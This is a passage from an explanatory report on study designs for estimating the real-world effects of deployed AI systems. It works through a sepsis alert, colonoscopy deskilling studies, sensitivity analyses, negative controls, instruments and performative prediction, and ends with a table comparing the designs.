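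| Comparison | Fall in mortality | Lives saved among 1,152 patients |
|---|---|---|
| With the period before launch | 0.8 points | 9 |
| With the forecast | 1.9 points | 22 |

More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the forecast that mortality would have risen. The forecast may be right, but the earlier records cover less than two full winters, and COVID-19 disrupted both. One check would be to pretend that the alert had launched a year earlier, forecast mortality for that winter from the data before it, and compare the forecast with actual mortality. If the forecast was wrong by two points when nothing had launched, an apparent benefit of 1.9 points would be weak evidence that the alert reduced mortality.

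The alert could also have changed who counted as having sepsis because, as in the study of Epic's second model, the definition depended on doctors ordering a blood culture and antibiotics. The two departments had 7.2 sepsis patients a day before launch and 7.9 after, or about 110 more than expected over 145 days. If all 110 were patients with mild illness who would have survived anyway, they alone would have lowered mortality from 10.3% to 9.3%. Winter infections could equally explain the increase. The median severity of illness was the same in both periods, but an extra 10% of patients would barely change it.

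Some of the evidence favours the alert. Patients received the full set of recommended treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with a forecast of 48.4%, and the extra treatment could plausibly have saved lives. Boussina and colleagues also report that the hospitals ran no other improvement campaigns at the time. But mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Nurses also received training and regular feedback, so the estimate is for the whole package, not the software alone.

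A comparison group would have made the result more convincing. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at places without the system from the change at places with it:

effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose mortality at similar hospitals without the alert had risen from 10.0% to 10.6% over the same period. The estimated effect would be −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4 points. This assumes that mortality in the two groups of hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the alert, even if one group's mortality was higher. Analysts usually check this assumption by doing the same calculation for two periods before the launch, when the answer should be close to zero. In San Diego both departments started using the alert at the same time, so there was no comparison group.

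### Whether AI weakens doctors' own detection

Before-and-after comparisons can also measure how a system changes the people who use it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The clinics used the software only on some days. The study compared how well 19 experienced doctors did without it before and after they had started using it on other days.

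Their measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After launch, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After launch, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused this, these doctors would miss more growths whenever the software was off or broken. Trials that switch AI on and off in the same clinic would also exaggerate its benefit. Here, detection with AI on was 2.9 points higher than with it off, but 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived.

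That last figure is also a reason for doubt, because detection with AI should have been above 28.4% if AI helps doctors and nothing else had changed. The doctors may have begun to search less carefully even with AI on, but it's also possible that the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were in more of a hurry.

Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar length of time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the drop could be due to doctors being tired or rushed. Patients from the waiting list may also have differed from earlier patients, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in over a third of cases.

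The timing makes these explanations hard to separate from an effect of AI. The researchers left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after launch, to give doctors time to get used to the software. At the autumn's pace, that many would have taken about six weeks, so most of the post-launch data probably come from after the suspension. A comparison with clinics that were just as affected by the suspension but had no AI would help to settle the question.

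Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as another possible explanation, because detection rates fell most at the clinics where they started highest. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the clinics that started with low rates should then have improved, and rates fell at all four clinics.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but dispute that it is a reason to retreat from AI. They argue that when software reliably does one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. In reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

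A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The odds of finding one after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that interval, but its own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with the Norwegian one.

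Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary loss of vigilance would appear only in the Polish data. The studies also counted different growths. The Norwegian study lasted much longer, so its doctors had time to improve for reasons unrelated to AI. That could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the seven less experienced doctors.

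### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. A sensitivity analysis asks what an unrecorded difference would have to look like to explain it. For a trait that patients either have or don't have, the calculation is:

bias = change in the share of patients with the trait × difference the trait makes

In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, a gap of 20.8 points. If an unrecorded trait raised the detection rate by the same amount, the share of patients with that trait would have to fall by 6.0 / 20.8, or 29 percentage points, to produce the whole six-point drop. A fall of 1.6 / 20.8, or about 8 points, would be enough to make the drop no longer statistically significant.

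Among the recorded traits, the share of men rose by 7.4 percentage points between the two periods and the share of patients who had sedation rose by 4.8. An unrecorded trait could therefore plausibly have shifted by 8 points, but a shift of 29 points is hard to believe. Differences between patients could well account for part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

Researchers often report a single number called the E-value instead. It is the smallest risk ratio that a confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain a result completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (or its inverse if the ratio is below 1), the formula is:

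E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here the ratio is 28.4 / 22.4, or 1.27, which gives an E-value of about 1.86. To explain the whole difference, a confounder would have to be 1.86 times as common in one period as in the other and also change the chance of finding an adenoma by a factor of 1.86. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

The E-value can be misleading when a change affects everyone at once. If all the doctors were busier after January, the heavier workload coincided almost exactly with the use of AI, and it would only have to reduce detection by about a fifth to explain the whole result. Judging whether a heavier workload could do that requires other evidence, such as detection rates on busy and quiet days before AI was introduced.

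### Confirmed and unconfirmed alerts

When everyone gets an alert, researchers can compare patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they didn't, but the comparison may mislead. Boussina and colleagues cite a 2022 study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, in which Adams and others found lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays among patients whose alerts a clinician had confirmed.

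A clinician's response to an alert depends on the patient. A doctor may quickly confirm an alert for someone with textbook symptoms, but hesitate over a cancer patient whose fever has several possible causes. If the first kind of patient is also easier to treat, patients whose alerts were confirmed will do better even if the alerts had no effect. The bias could go the other way if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients. Adjusting for severity helps only to the extent that the records include what the doctor saw.

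The San Diego study contains a similar comparison, and its details show how large the problem can be. Nurses could respond to an alert in three ways or close it without answering. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, patients received antibiotics earlier if the nurse had responded:

| Nurse's response | Time to antibiotics, compared with no response |
|---|---|
| Will notify the doctor immediately | 20 hours sooner |
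| Treatment or tests already in progress | 19 hours sooner |
| No infection suspected | 13 hours sooner |

Boussina and colleagues treat the top row as a plausible explanation for the fall in mortality, but most of the 20 hours probably reflects differences between the patients who got each response rather than the effect of the response. The difference is almost as large in the middle row, where staff had started treatment or tests before the nurse responded. Even patients whom the nurse did not suspect of having an infection seem to have received antibiotics much earlier than patients whose alerts got no response, although the interval for that estimate just includes zero.

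The middle row is a negative control, a comparison in which the system should have no effect. If an effect appears, the method is biased. The placebo analysis in the German breast-screening study was another. Analysts can also use an outcome that the system can't influence. A sepsis alert, for example, should not change how many patients with broken wrists return to hospital. If cars with driver assistance switched on are hit less often per mile while standing at red lights, they probably spend less time there. Finding no effect in a negative control is reassuring only if the control shares the suspected source of bias and has enough data to detect it.

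Timing can also bias a comparison of confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert, 40 die within an hour before anyone can respond, and staff then confirm alerts for half of the other 960. Suppose confirmation has no effect on deaths, and 48 patients in each half die later.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the first hour | 0 | 40 |
| Later deaths | 48 | 48 |
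| Patients | 480 | 520 |
| Mortality | 10% | 17% |

Confirmation seems to cut deaths by about 40%, but only because patients had to survive the first hour to be in the confirmed group. Counting deaths from the end of that hour, when each group has 480 living patients, gives a death rate of 10% in both.

Target-trial emulation is a way to avoid such mistakes. The analyst first writes down the randomised trial that would answer the question, including who could enter, what each group would receive, when follow-up would start and which outcome would count. The analyst then applies the same rules to the records, so that eligibility, assignment and follow-up all start at the same moment.

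Emulating a randomised trial with observational data makes clear what question the analyst is asking. A trial of a sepsis alert would show alerts for some patients and hide them for others. In a comparison of confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, both groups got the alert. Even a perfect analysis would therefore measure the effect of confirming the alert, not the effect of deploying it. But emulation doesn't remove unmeasured confounding.

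### Differences between decision-makers

Sometimes chance decides who handles a case, even if it doesn't decide who gets the system. Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty. One uses an AI tool for 80% of patients and the other for 30%, and 4.8% and 4.3% of their patients come to harm. Dividing the difference in harm by the difference in use gives the tool's effect:

(4.8 − 4.3) / (0.80 − 0.30) = +1 percentage point

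The doctor on duty serves as an instrument, something that affects whether people use the system but has no other connection with the outcome. The calculation is the same as for random encouragement, with the rota in place of the email. In courts, the usual instrument is the judge's leniency. The estimate applies only to cases that the two decision-makers would treat differently. It is valid only if the doctor who uses the tool more would use it on every patient the other doctor would.

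The assumption most likely to fail is that the doctors affect patients only through their use of the tool. Doctors who like new software may also be younger, more careful or more willing to order tests. The division magnifies any effect these traits have on harm. If the first doctor's patients would have had 0.6 percentage points less harm even without the tool, the recorded rates would be 4.2% and 4.3%, and the tool would appear to prevent harm.

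Analysts can check whether the rota gives the two doctors similar patients. They can also compare the doctors' results on days when the software was down. If the results still differ, the instrument is not valid.

### Separating a prediction from the facts behind it

A hospital that plans to replace its model needs to know how the predictions themselves affect patients. That is hard to learn from records because the model calculates each prediction from the patient's features, which also affect the outcome directly. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that in general the two effects can't be separated if the model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction for the same features.

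Suppose x is how ill a patient is, from 0 to 1. The model predicts a risk of 0.5x, and the recorded rate of bad outcomes is 0.4x. Two explanations fit these records perfectly:

- Predictions have no effect, and illness leads to a risk of 0.4x.
- Illness leads to a risk of 0.9x, but doctors respond to the predictions and prevent 0.5x of it.

Now the hospital installs a model that predicts only 0.3x. Under the first explanation nothing changes, but under the second, doctors do less and the risk for the sickest patients rises from 40% to 60%. The hospital cannot work out which to expect from its old records, however many it has, because they contain no two equally ill patients with different predictions. This is a failure of overlap, one of the conditions for identifying an effect from observational data.

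Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the effects can be separated:

- **The predictions contain random noise.** Some developers add noise to protect privacy, for example. If it raises some patients' predictions by 0.1 and their outcomes don't change, the first explanation is right. If bad outcomes fall by ten points, the second is.
- **The predictions are discrete.** A label such as "high risk" changes abruptly at a threshold, while the direct effect of illness presumably changes smoothly. Regression discontinuity relies on the same contrast.
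- **The model is more complex than reality.** If the direct effect of illness follows a straight line but the predictions follow a complicated curve, any trace of that curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. The analyst has to assume that the direct effect is simple.

The analyst can then train a second model that takes both the features and the original prediction as inputs, and use it to estimate what would happen under different predictions. This requires a record of the predictions people saw at the time, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge organisations to keep one.

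Perdomo and colleagues tried this on the Wisconsin data. The state retrained its model every year, so similar students in different years could get slightly different scores, and the researchers treated these differences as random. Adding the scores and labels to the students' features raised the AUC for predicting graduation only from 0.862 to 0.863.

That is weak evidence that the scores had no effect. The variation between years may have been too small or not really random, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge. The test could also have missed an effect that matters to hundreds of students a year. If the label raised the graduation rate by five percentage points for the 11% of students who were high-risk, knowing the label would reduce the average squared error by at most 0.05² × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.0002. The errors were 0.052 for both models, rounded to the nearest 0.001, so rounding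 could have hidden the difference.

Boeken and colleagues instead use records of what people do with and without the system. They call the variables through which the system has its whole effect a domain pivot. In the simplest case, these are the patient's features and the doctor's action.

Take the stroke example, in which the risk is 20% with a drug and 50% without it. Suppose 90% of patients get the drug after the model's launch, so 23% have a stroke. The hospital has no reliable stroke figures from before launch, but its pharmacy records show that 30% of similar patients got the drug then. The stroke rate without the model would be:

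(0.30 × 20%) + (0.70 × 50%) = 41%

The deployment effect is therefore 23 − 41 = −18 points. The same approach can work in the other direction. A hospital could run a short pilot to see how a model changes prescriptions, then use older records to predict the effect on strokes, which take years to appear.

The method assumes that the model affects strokes only through this drug. If its warnings also persuade patients to stop smoking, the calculation will miss that benefit. A hospital could check this assumption by comparing patients who didn't get the drug before launch with similar patients who didn't get it afterwards. If their outcomes differ, the model may be working in some other way, or something else in the hospital may have changed. The method also needs accurate estimates of the risks with and without the drug, which unmeasured confounding can bias.

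### Choosing a design

The right design depends on what varied when the system came into use. All the designs below estimate effects while people supervise the system, so none gives its error rate without supervision. Researchers can test any of these designs with negative controls and sensitivity analysis. Matched crash benchmarks, corrections for treatment effects and bounds for missing outcomes address the more specific problems described in earlier sections.

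| Design | Main assumption | Safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | Nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold | Does an alert help or harm people close to the threshold? |
| Before-and-after forecast | Earlier data predict what would have happened without the launch | Did outcomes change when the system arrived? |
| Difference-in-differences | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | What did the launch do at the places that adopted it? |
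| Decision-maker as instrument | Chance assigns cases, and decision-makers affect outcomes only through their use of the system | What does the system do in cases where its use depends on who decides? |
| Target-trial emulation | The records include every common cause of use and outcome | What would a trial of a specific policy have found? |
| Predicting from predictions | Similar people got different predictions, or the direct effect has a simple form | Would a different model change outcomes? |
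| Domain pivot | The system works only through recorded actions | What would outcomes have been without the system? |
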